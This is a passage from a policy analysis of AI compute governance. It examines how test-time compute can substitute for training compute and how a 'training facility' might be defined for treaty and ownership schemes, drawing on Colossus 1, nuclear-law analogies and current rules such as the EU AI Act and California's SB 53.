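In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked Ord's argument against public test results. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ord's example describes a way around that limit.

The scores and token counts came from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and most of the training compute figures were Epoch AI's estimates. Ruiloba Portilla used four tests: GPQA Diamond, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens used, each wider than the last by a fixed factor, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for each group of models with similar training compute,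 with each group spanning half an order of magnitude.

Scores rose with the number of tokens, but by less and less, and eventually leveled off. Models with more training compute did better at any number of tokens. To measure the trade-off, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. He reports that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference.

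This is nearly the same as Ord's rate, since 1/1.4 is about 0.71. But the token counts that Ruiloba Portilla quotes imply a lower figure than 1.4. Models at 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens and models at 10^25 needed 111,300, a ratio of 14.4, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. A figure of 1.4 would require a ratio of 25. The width of the compute bands may explain the difference, because models in neighboring bands need not be exactly a factor of ten apart. If the lower figure is right, test-time compute would be a better substitute for training compute than Ord assumed.

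| Estimate | Extra inference that replaces 10 times the training | Ord's 10^24 FLOP model with 10,000 times the inference, if there is no plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's formula | 27 times | 10^26.8 |
| Ord, revised range | 10 to 125 times | 10^25.9 to 10^28 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 25 times | 10^26.9 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 14 times | 10^27.5 |

Counting tokens also overstates how much inference compute is needed to replace training compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the usual scaling guideline, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so generating 14.4 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times the FLOP. This correction is rough, since real models often depart from the guideline.

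Ruiloba Portilla also compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took about nine times as much compute to train. He measured how much each model's score improved between its low and high reasoning settings. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model gained more on harder tests.

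This is unhelpful for a developer trying to replace training compute, because a weaker model most needs help on the hardest tasks. Ruiloba Portilla writes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but that claim doesn't fit his own comparison. Each of these slopes comes from only two points, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

The plateaus are limited evidence too. Each band contains different models, and a model that uses a huge number of tokens may just be inefficient, so a flat average across models doesn't prove that any particular model stopped improving. Scores also can't rise above 100 percent, which flattens the curve on easier tests. Ruiloba Portilla names other weaknesses, including sparse data, rough estimates of training compute and a bias toward science and mathematics. He also left out making repeated attempts and selecting among them,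 which is one of the main ways to use a lot of inference.

### Where the gains level off

Estimates of the exchange rate between training and test-time compute are close, so the dispute is mainly about how far one can replace the other. Ord's example requires the rate to hold across four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI says the trade-off works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

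Newer tests suggest the limit is much higher for long tasks than for exam questions. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested leading models with much larger token budgets than usual. About 8 percent of the institute's short cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. In a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. On software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent.

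More compute helped most when agents could check their own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. In earlier cybersecurity tests, AISI found that scores kept rising, but each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, so steady improvement required exponential growth in spending.

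Task length may explain much of the difference from Ruiloba Portilla's results. AISI finds that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A model therefore gains little from using more than several thousand tokens on an exam question, but it can make use of far more on a large software project.

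But a weaker model that keeps improving doesn't necessarily catch up with a stronger one. AISI measures the length, in human working time, of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The table shows how that length changed for one recent model and for the estimated frontier.

| Token budget per task | One recent model | Current frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | About 40 minutes | About 2 hours |
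| 50 million | About 4 hours | About 14 hours |

With 20 times the tokens, the recent model outperforms the frontier model running on the smaller budget, but it falls well behind when both use the larger one. Better training methods probably account for part of this gap, which therefore isn't a direct measure of training compute. Still, a developer that relies on test-time compute can keep up only with rivals that use less of it, and the owners of the best models can buy it too.

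Roberts and colleagues built a formula that includes both kinds of compute. It predicts a model's error after k attempts, measured as the average of −log(pass@k), from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to data. More attempts shrink only the last term, while the terms for model size and training data stay the same, so the formula always produces a plateau. The formula is a simplification, but it fitted their results well and agreed with a second method that predicted accuracy directly.

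They used the formula to find the best model for a developer that knows in advance its model will make many attempts. An inference budget that covers one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model also covers ten by a 7-billion-parameter model. With training compute held fixed, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The experiments covered 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters each, on fairly easy tasks, so applying the result to frontier models requires a large extrapolation.

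If the result holds at scale, test-time compute could reduce the need for a single large site even when it doesn't lower total training compute. A model with a tenth of the parameters has gradients a tenth of the size, so its training is easier to split between sites with slower connections.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost of long reasoning

Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns as runs grow, and that it improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. If he is right, much of the benefit of a reinforcement-learning run appears only when the trained model is given the compute to reason at length.

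Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes how Ord compared test-time compute with reinforcement learning using OpenAI's chart for o1. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics test rose from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times as much test-time compute, and from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning added about half as many points per tenfold increase, Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He finds a similar pattern in later OpenAI models.

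Combining this with his exchange rate implies that if one order of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute is worth half an order of magnitude of inference compute, it is worth only 0.35 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would then take 2/0.35, or 5.7, orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning compute, about a 500,000-fold increase.

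Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs provide much of the benefit, and that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But it considers the evidence on reinforcement learning limited, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart, there are few data points, and better methods can change the slope. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer algorithm improved performance more than twice as fast as GRPO, though with much less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

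Epoch AI also objects that long reasoning gets cheaper over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls 5- to 10-fold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

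Other estimates are much higher. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running Artificial Analysis's general index fell by a median of 73-fold per year, but his figure ranges from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on how he averages the data and whether he includes one outlier. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in practice.

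Falling costs help developers without access to a large cluster, but with a delay. Much of the saving comes from newer, better-trained models, some of which were trained on the output of frontier models. A developer with cheap inference can therefore match last year's frontier models for much less money, while the companies training new models move ahead. Hardware and software improvements also make each unit of inference cheaper for everyone. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity.

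### When inference becomes training

A developer can also produce training data by running a model with a lot of test-time compute and keeping the good results. Using extra compute to improve results in this way is called amplification. The developer then trains the next model to produce those results with less compute, which is called distillation. Repeating this cycle is known as iterated distillation and amplification.

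Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go, is the clearest example. It began with a neural network with random weights. For any board position, the network estimated which moves were promising and which player would win. A search program ran the network thousands of times to look ahead through possible moves, and so chose better moves than the network could have alone.

In each round, the system used this search to play 25,000 games against itself. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search favored and the winners of the games. The improved network made the search stronger in the next round, which produced better training data.

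After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. By then its Elo rating with search was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network had learned only from games its own search had generated, and without search it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

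By the end, training had captured much of what the extra inference had found, but far from all of it. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to let it reason at length, select the best answers, and train a new model to give them with little or no reasoning. Ord is unsure this would work. Progress could stop after a few rounds, or each round could require a larger model. Go also has exact rules and a definite winner, so the training signal was always correct. Mathematics and programming come closest to this, which may be why Ord thinks the method could produce superhuman ability in some fields but not others.

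Parts of the cycle are already common. Ordinary reinforcement learning can turn a problem that the model solves once in 16 attempts into one that it usually solves on the first try. Developers also train small models on the reasoning of large ones, which Epoch AI cites as one reason costs fall. But a small model trained this way usually performs worse than the large one, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept surpassing its own previous best.

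There is little public evidence that a leading developer has run the full cycle on a language model. Ord cites reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, which would be one round. In October 2025, he wrote that nobody had yet seen a lab use the repeated method successfully on language models, which he considered a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla finds only indirect signs. Models have been shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, so generating data with them takes less compute. But developers would also want small models to reduce the cost of serving customers.

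The method would move much of the work of training into inference, which data centers that normally serve customers could do. A small round of further training on the resulting data could then take place on a modest cluster. Ord also suggests using the data to pretrain a new base model, because developers may be running short of good human text. In that case, test-time compute would make the largest clusters more valuable by giving their owners new data to train on.

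## What counts as a training facility

The third premise of the ownership argument is that inspectors can tell training sites apart from data centers that serve customers. To do so, they would need a definition of a training facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty as a draft legal text. Under the draft, a medium-sized training run could start only with the written approval of American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility." The draft defines twenty terms, but not "training facility." The omission matters little when a whole run takes place in one building, but Composer 2 had its trainer in one cluster and its rollouts in others on two continents, so the inspectors would have had to decide which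 building to visit.

### Five possible definitions

A legislator could draw the line in at least five ways.

1. Physical capacity: a site counts if its chips can together perform more than a set number of operations per second, over links above a set speed.
2. Main purpose: a site counts if its owner designed it primarily for training, or if training takes up more than half of its chip time in a year.
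3. Weight updates: a site counts if its chips calculate new weights for a model, using more than a set amount of FLOP.
4. Contribution: a site counts if it does more than a set amount of computation for a training run, including rollouts, scoring and the generation of training data, wherever the trainer is.
5. Control: the rule applies to the company that can start, stop and change a large run and that receives the resulting weights. Its duties cover every site the run uses, and no site has a status of its own.

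Capacity is the simplest to measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a worldwide pause on large runs, distinguishes the total operations in a run from the rate at which a cluster can perform them. It gives 10^20 operations per second as a typical proposed limit for a cluster. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit corresponds to about 101,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days. The paper would use link speed only for secondary checks, because it is too complex and variable to be the main test.

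The treaty draft sets its limit about 6,300 times lower, at the equivalent of 16 H100s. It treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same job. A cluster also exceeds the limit if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Kimi K2.5 takes up 1,040 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so a company running two copies at one site would be over the limit.

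The result of a purpose test depends on how the law measures purpose. In the earlier example of a reinforcement-learning run, weight updates took 75 percent of the FLOP but only 27 percent of the chip time. If the law treated only weight updates as training and measured purpose by chip time, a cluster that did nothing except reinforcement learning would count as mainly an inference site. Counting rollouts as training would fix this, but inspectors would then have to distinguish rollouts from customers' requests.

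The weight-update definition needs careful wording too. Every rollout cluster for Composer 2 replaced some of its weights every few minutes, using files from the trainer. A law that covered any site where weights change would include these clusters, while one that covered only sites that calculate the changes would not.

Under the contribution definition, a site's status can depend on what someone does later. If a company generates answers for customers in March and trains on them in June, the data center that produced them has contributed to a training run, though nobody there could have known it in March. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, raises the question of how far back to trace contributions. Epoch AI points out that the small model's quality depends on the larger model's training as well as on the outputs it produced. DistilBERT, an early example,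 kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. If the larger model's training counts as a contribution, then the site where it took place, perhaps years earlier, also contributed.

The company that controls a training run may not own the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, for example, had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably its only or main user. Cloud companies also sell access to developers' models on machines that the developers may be unable to switch to research. These services probably accounted for about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Applying a rule based on control would require checking the contracts, because the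 facility's owner would often not be the company controlling the run.

### Colossus 1 changes tenants

Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, went from training Grok to serving Anthropic's customers. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* says it was originally built to train Grok. SpaceX's AI division leased it in May 2026 to Anthropic, which needed more capacity quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

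SpaceXAI, the site's owner, says in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic plans to use the site to improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. Anthropic describes the same immediate purpose and adds that it will have all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. The company raised several usage limits for customers on the day of the announcement.

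Neither company promises that the site will be used only for inference. SpaceXAI describes it as suitable for training, fine-tuning, inference and other high-performance computing. Anthropic says in its announcement that it trains and runs Claude on Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips. An inspector who relied on these statements would know how the tenant first intended to use the site, but not how it was using it six months later.

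There are two accounts of why SpaceX gave up the site. Musk wrote, in a post that Willison quotes, that the company had already moved training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account, in which SpaceX had trouble with delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and the site's aging network and mix of chip generations made matters worse. Both accounts could be true, since SpaceX could have moved its training because of these problems.

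If Bloomberg is right, Colossus 1 was less useful for training than its capacity suggested. Even if every chip were only as fast as an H100, the site could perform about 2.2 × 10^20 operations per second, more than twice the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, yet Bloomberg's account is that its owner found it hard to use for its own models. The delays also suggest that linking campuses can be harder in practice than Epoch AI's calculation for 23 sites implies, although that calculation assumed a network designed for the job.

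Either side can also end the lease with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted by Willison, 2026), which sets the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The prospectus says that the agreements cover capacity at Colossus 2, so a competitor was renting part of that site while SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, there.

The companies later enlarged the deal. *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (TMTPost, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's filing, puts the deal's maximum value at $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that under the new terms neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. A regulator that classified Colossus 1 by its use in 2026 might have to reconsider as early as April 2027.

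### Hard cases

The table applies each definition to five cases. The first is an inference company whose cluster mostly produces rollouts for another firm, as Fireworks AI's clusters did for Cursor. The second is a serving fleet that produces rollouts when traffic is low, as Cursor's did and as the ROSE system would allow more widely. The third is a site that uses a finished model to write training data. The fourth is Colossus 1 under Anthropic's stated plan to use it only for customers. The fifth is a cluster of 5,000 H100s that trains a model on rollouts from large fleets elsewhere.

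We assume that each site other than Colossus 1 has the equivalent of 1,000 to 50,000 H100s with fast links and performs enough computation to exceed any FLOP minimum.

| Definition | Rollouts for another firm | Serving fleet, rollouts at night | Data from a finished model | Colossus 1 under lease | Small trainer, remote fleets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity above 16 H100s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
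| Capacity above 10^20 operations per second | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Main purpose | Yes, if rollouts count as training | No | Yes, if making data counts as training | Yes, by its original design | Yes |
| Weight updates | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Contribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Control: who is responsible | The firm that ordered the rollouts | The company running the training | The company that trains on the data | Nobody, while no run uses the site | The developer |

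The high capacity limit gives the worst result. Of the five sites in the table, it selects only Colossus 1, the one site that does no work for a training run. Lowering the limit to 16 H100s brings in all five, along with nearly every other professional AI data center. A single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips would exceed that limit, as would three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. A state that took ownership on that basis would own the AI industry's computers, which the proposal to take over only the largest clusters was meant to avoid.

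The contribution definition could apply almost as widely, even with a high minimum. A serving fleet of 50,000 H100s that generates rollouts for six hours every night at 5 percent utilization would contribute about 5 × 10^22 FLOP a night and pass 10^24 in 19 nights. If a company trains on its customers' sessions, as Cursor does, its whole serving fleet would count as a training facility, even with no chips set aside for training.

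Defining a training facility as a site that updates weights comes closest to what the ownership argument requires, because a run can't continue without a trainer. But this definition leaves out a quarter of the chips in the reinforcement-learning stage, by Cassano's estimate, and 87 percent of the chip time in the earlier example with discarded rollouts. It also covers many small sites unless the minimum is high, because companies of all sizes fine-tune models. A state that set the minimum high enough to exclude those sites would have to decide how large a reinforcement-learning run it was willing to miss.

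A test based on a site's main purpose works well for the trainer but poorly for sites that do several jobs. It leaves out a large serving fleet that spends 40 percent of its chip time on rollouts but includes a much smaller cluster that spends 60 percent. A test based on a site's original design has a different problem, because SpaceXAI could argue that it designed Colossus 1 for inference as well as training.

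### Reactors that both use and make fissile material

Nuclear law had to deal with a similar mix of uses. A power reactor uses up uranium-235 to produce heat, but it also turns some of its other uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* had one category for facilities that produce "special nuclear material" (plutonium and enriched uranium) and another for facilities that use it.

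A production facility was any equipment that the Atomic Energy Commission found capable of making enough of the material to matter for national security, or of making it in a way that affected public health and safety. The definition of a utilization facility applied the same tests to equipment that could use the material, and added equipment specially suited to using atomic energy. Both definitions depended on what the equipment could do, so a large power reactor could meet both.

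The Commission's regulation separated the two categories for reactors. eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions*, the current version of a rule that dates from 1956, classifies a reactor as a production facility if it is "designed or used primarily for the formation of plutonium or uranium-233." Any other reactor is a utilization facility. An ordinary power reactor is therefore a utilization facility, even though it makes plutonium every day.

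The word "primarily" applies only to reactors. A plant that separates plutonium isotopes counts as a production facility if it was designed or is used for that purpose, even as a minor part of its work. So does a plant that processes irradiated material containing plutonium or enriched uranium. The exceptions are narrow and mostly concern quantity. They include laboratory-scale plants for experiments or analysis, and certain licensed plants that process no more than 100 grams of enriched uranium and 15 grams of other special nuclear material in a batch.

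This division fits AI better than a single test would. A serving data center resembles a power reactor, because it has a large commercial use and can contribute to training on the side. A trainer resembles a separation plant, because it exists to make the product the law is concerned with. A law modeled on the nuclear rule would cover any site that calculates weight updates above a small exempt amount, but would cover inference sites only if they worked primarily for training runs. Of the cases in the table, it would cover the small trainer and the company that mostly makes rollouts for another firm, but not the serving fleet that helps with training at night.

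The category determined who could own a facility, because the ownership rule, as it later stood in the U.S. Code, covered only production facilities. In 1954 the government had a second safeguard. Congress had kept government title to all special nuclear material in the country, so a private power company did not own the plutonium it made as a by-product. The "primarily" test could therefore be lenient toward reactors.

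An AI law that copied the test without claiming the weights would lack this protection. A developer could do a large share of a training run at a site that the law treated as commercial and keep the resulting weights. Claiming the weights would help only partly, because they are easy to copy.

The exemption for nuclear research facilities offers a more useful model. It compares a facility's potential rate of production with the amount needed for a weapon, over a reasonable period. The equivalent test for an AI site would be

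F × u × T ≥ C

where F is the number of operations its chips can perform per second, u is their utilization, T is the period in seconds and C is the size of the run that the law is meant to control. For a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, F has to be about 3.2 × 10^19, or 33,000 H100s. Colossus 1 could complete such a run in roughly 13 days.

The result depends mostly on C. If the law is meant to stop a reinforcement-learning run of 10^23 FLOP on an existing model, the same formula gives only 33 H100s. A capacity limit that makes sense for pretraining is about a thousand times too high for a run of that size. No single limit can cover both kinds of run without also covering ordinary data centers.

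### What current rules count

Most laws regulate models, so they don't need to define a training facility. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that the Act counts compute spent on generating synthetic data, which President Biden's executive order did not. By the same reasoning, rollouts should count, since they are text that a model generates for its own training. They would add to the total wherever the chips are. The EU's approach is therefore close to the contribution definition, except that it places duties on the model's provider and none on the site.

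The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover companies that build on someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original's training compute. Cursor used several times Kimi K2.5's pretraining compute to make Composer 2.5, so it would count as the provider of a new model. A company that used 30 percent would normally remain a modifier, even though reinforcement learning on that scale can greatly improve a model.

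California's SB 53, also from 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. On the rough estimates given earlier, Composer 2.5 would be below the threshold at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the larger model that Cursor planned to train with SpaceX would be above it. The duties apply to the developer, even if it rents all its chips.

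New York's legislature used the same 10^26 threshold when it first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, along with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million in compute, so it would have included some models whose own training used far less compute than the threshold. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

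The US chip rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Whether the chips' owner needs a license depends on who uses them remotely, so the rule addresses developers who use a cluster from another country, which a test based on building ownership does not.

The MIRI draft would regulate both training runs and sites. It defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

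Scher and colleagues included the lower limit because many existing models already exceed 10^24 FLOP and some of their weights are public. Governments can't stop people from using the models with public weights, but they might stop people from improving them much. Of the rules discussed here, only this one has a limit specifically for the kind of training Cursor did. Cursor's part of Composer 2.5 used roughly 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 340 times that limit.

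The draft is less clear about how to count a reinforcement-learning run. It measures "the number of mathematical operations done" but doesn't specify whether generating rollouts is part of the process that optimizes the parameters. If the developer does one update per rollout token, counting generation raises the total by a third, from 6N to 8N FLOP per token trained on, where N is the number of parameters. If the developer discards 60 percent of its rollouts, counting generation raises the total from 6N to 11N. In that case, a developer that counted only weight updates could do a run nearly twice as large under the same limit.

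The limit for sites also fits the main ban better than it fits the limit on post-training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 73 days to reach 10^23. A small group with a public model could therefore quickly break the post-training limit on hardware that the draft leaves unmonitored.

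| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute, including synthetic data | 10^25 FLOP | Model |
| California's SB 53 | Original training and later changes | 10^26 operations | Model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Training compute and cost, or distillation | 10^26 operations and $100 million, or $5 million if distilled | Model |
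| US chip rule, November 2026 | Remote supply of computing power to Chinese companies | "Significant" computing power | Chip |
| MIRI draft, ban on large runs | Compute in one run | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Run |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | Chips at one site or working together | 16 H100s | Site or cluster |

None of these rules has to separate training sites from serving sites in advance. The MIRI draft comes closest to regulating sites, but it would monitor every cluster above a very low limit and then check what the chips were doing. It can include so many clusters because owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models for customers. An ownership scheme has to specify which buildings will be taken before their chips can be checked this way.

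### The "Inference Gap" objection

Rules that count training compute also miss what happens after training. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026) argues that this makes them out of date. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched the published results of OpenAI's o1 but took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the EU's threshold.

The match between R1 and o1 doesn't show that longer reasoning made up for less training, because both models reason at length before answering and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. Caparelli Piochi's better evidence is the finding that small models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger at standard settings. This finding is consistent with the exchange rates between training and inference described earlier.

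A second criticism is that developers usually test a model's safety with a fixed inference budget before release, but a customer may later run it with a much larger one. *The Inference Gap* applies this criticism to companies' own safety policies as well as to the AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute's results support the criticism, since models could complete some cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of tens of millions of tokens. Caparelli Piochi also objects that outside auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, and that the reasoning they can see may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

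The paper recommends that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call to the model, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. These duties would attach to the deployed service, so they would apply to the serving data centers that an ownership scheme leaves privately owned.

A limit per call would still miss much of what agents do, because a declared maximum for one call doesn't show how many calls a user will make. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, for example, depended on about 10,000 agents working at once. Caparelli Piochi recognizes that a single agentic task can involve hundreds of calls, but the proposed declaration doesn't count them. The declaration also works only where a provider controls the machines. For models with public weights, the paper instead asks developers to publish the information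 with the model. It leaves distillation to a separate disclosure rule.

Epoch AI reaches a more moderate conclusion. It expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute, and considers training compute useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. A regulator can estimate training compute before a run and audit it afterward. Epoch AI also suggests regulating whole organizations, which would avoid disputes over whether a particular computation was training. This extends the control definition by making a company responsible for everything it does, not only its large runs.

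### What an inspector could distinguish

An inspector outside a data center can learn much more about its size than about what it is used for. Scher and colleagues think that a data center with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues about what the chips are doing. The load on chips that serve customers normally rises and falls with the customers' day, while a pretraining run keeps chips busy around the clock. But a company that fills its quiet hours with rollouts or overnight batch jobs would also show a steady load.

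Scher and colleagues compare this kind of monitoring with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors at former production sites could weigh and scan the trucks that left, but they could not enter the sites. For AI, the researchers conclude that reasonable confidence would probably require some access to the site itself, through inspectors, secure cameras or devices on the chips. American regulators already have inspectors on site in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

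Inspectors inside a facility could compare an operator's declared work with measurements of the machines and rerun some of that work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the links between chips. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference does, so slow cables would let a site run models but prevent it from training large ones. Scher and colleagues therefore consider it much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

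This approach can identify a trainer, but it does little to stop rollouts, which need no faster links than serving does. A fleet that receives one of Fireworks AI's 20.3 GiB files of changes every ten minutes averages about 0.3 gigabits per second of traffic, far below the 25 gigabits per second at which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster. The draft could still cover the fleet, because it also includes chips that work together on one job, but inspectors would have to know about the job.

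Someone with full access could look for other differences. A model that serves customers usually stays the same for days or weeks, while a rollout fleet receives new weights every few minutes. Rollouts also come in groups of attempts at the same task, and the results go back to a trainer instead of to many different users. These signs are useful when the site's operator cooperates. They are harder to see when rollouts arrive through the same interface as customers' requests, and the data center's owner may not be allowed to read either.

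Reliable remote checks would make this less intrusive, but the technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it will take two to five years to develop on-chip devices that can resist secret tampering by a government, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate. Until such devices exist, their draft would require inspectors to stay on site or operators to switch the chips off.

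A site that generates training data with a finished model is the hardest to identify. It receives no new weights and needs no link to a trainer, and the same model may be generating similar text for paying customers on other machines there. An inspector could examine every chip and still not know which text was for training. That information would be in the contracts and in the records of the company that received the text.

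## What a state that owned the pretraining clusters would control

The last premise of the ownership argument is that anyone shut out of the largest clusters can't reach the frontier another way. Suppose a government bought the biggest dense sites in its territory and did nothing else. Companies would keep their staff, customers, other data centers and every model they had already trained. The government's control would depend on what those companies could still do and where it let the weights of its own models go.

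### How much computing the state would hold

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the AI computing capacity running at the end of 2025, including 10 to 15 percent used by OpenAI. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, by the paper's estimate, and 12 to 16 million of these were probably running, depending on how long chips take to install.

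In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five, counting research, training and service to customers together.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Estimated share of Google's chips |
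| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | An OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | SpaceX's statements about Colossus |

The OpenAI figure is fairly solid. The company said it had 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, and a separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending was almost the same. The Anthropic figure depends on what a competitor told its investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and other uses, such as choosing advertisements. The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million chips, which is 38 percent of the total if 16 million chips were running and 51 percent if 12 million were.

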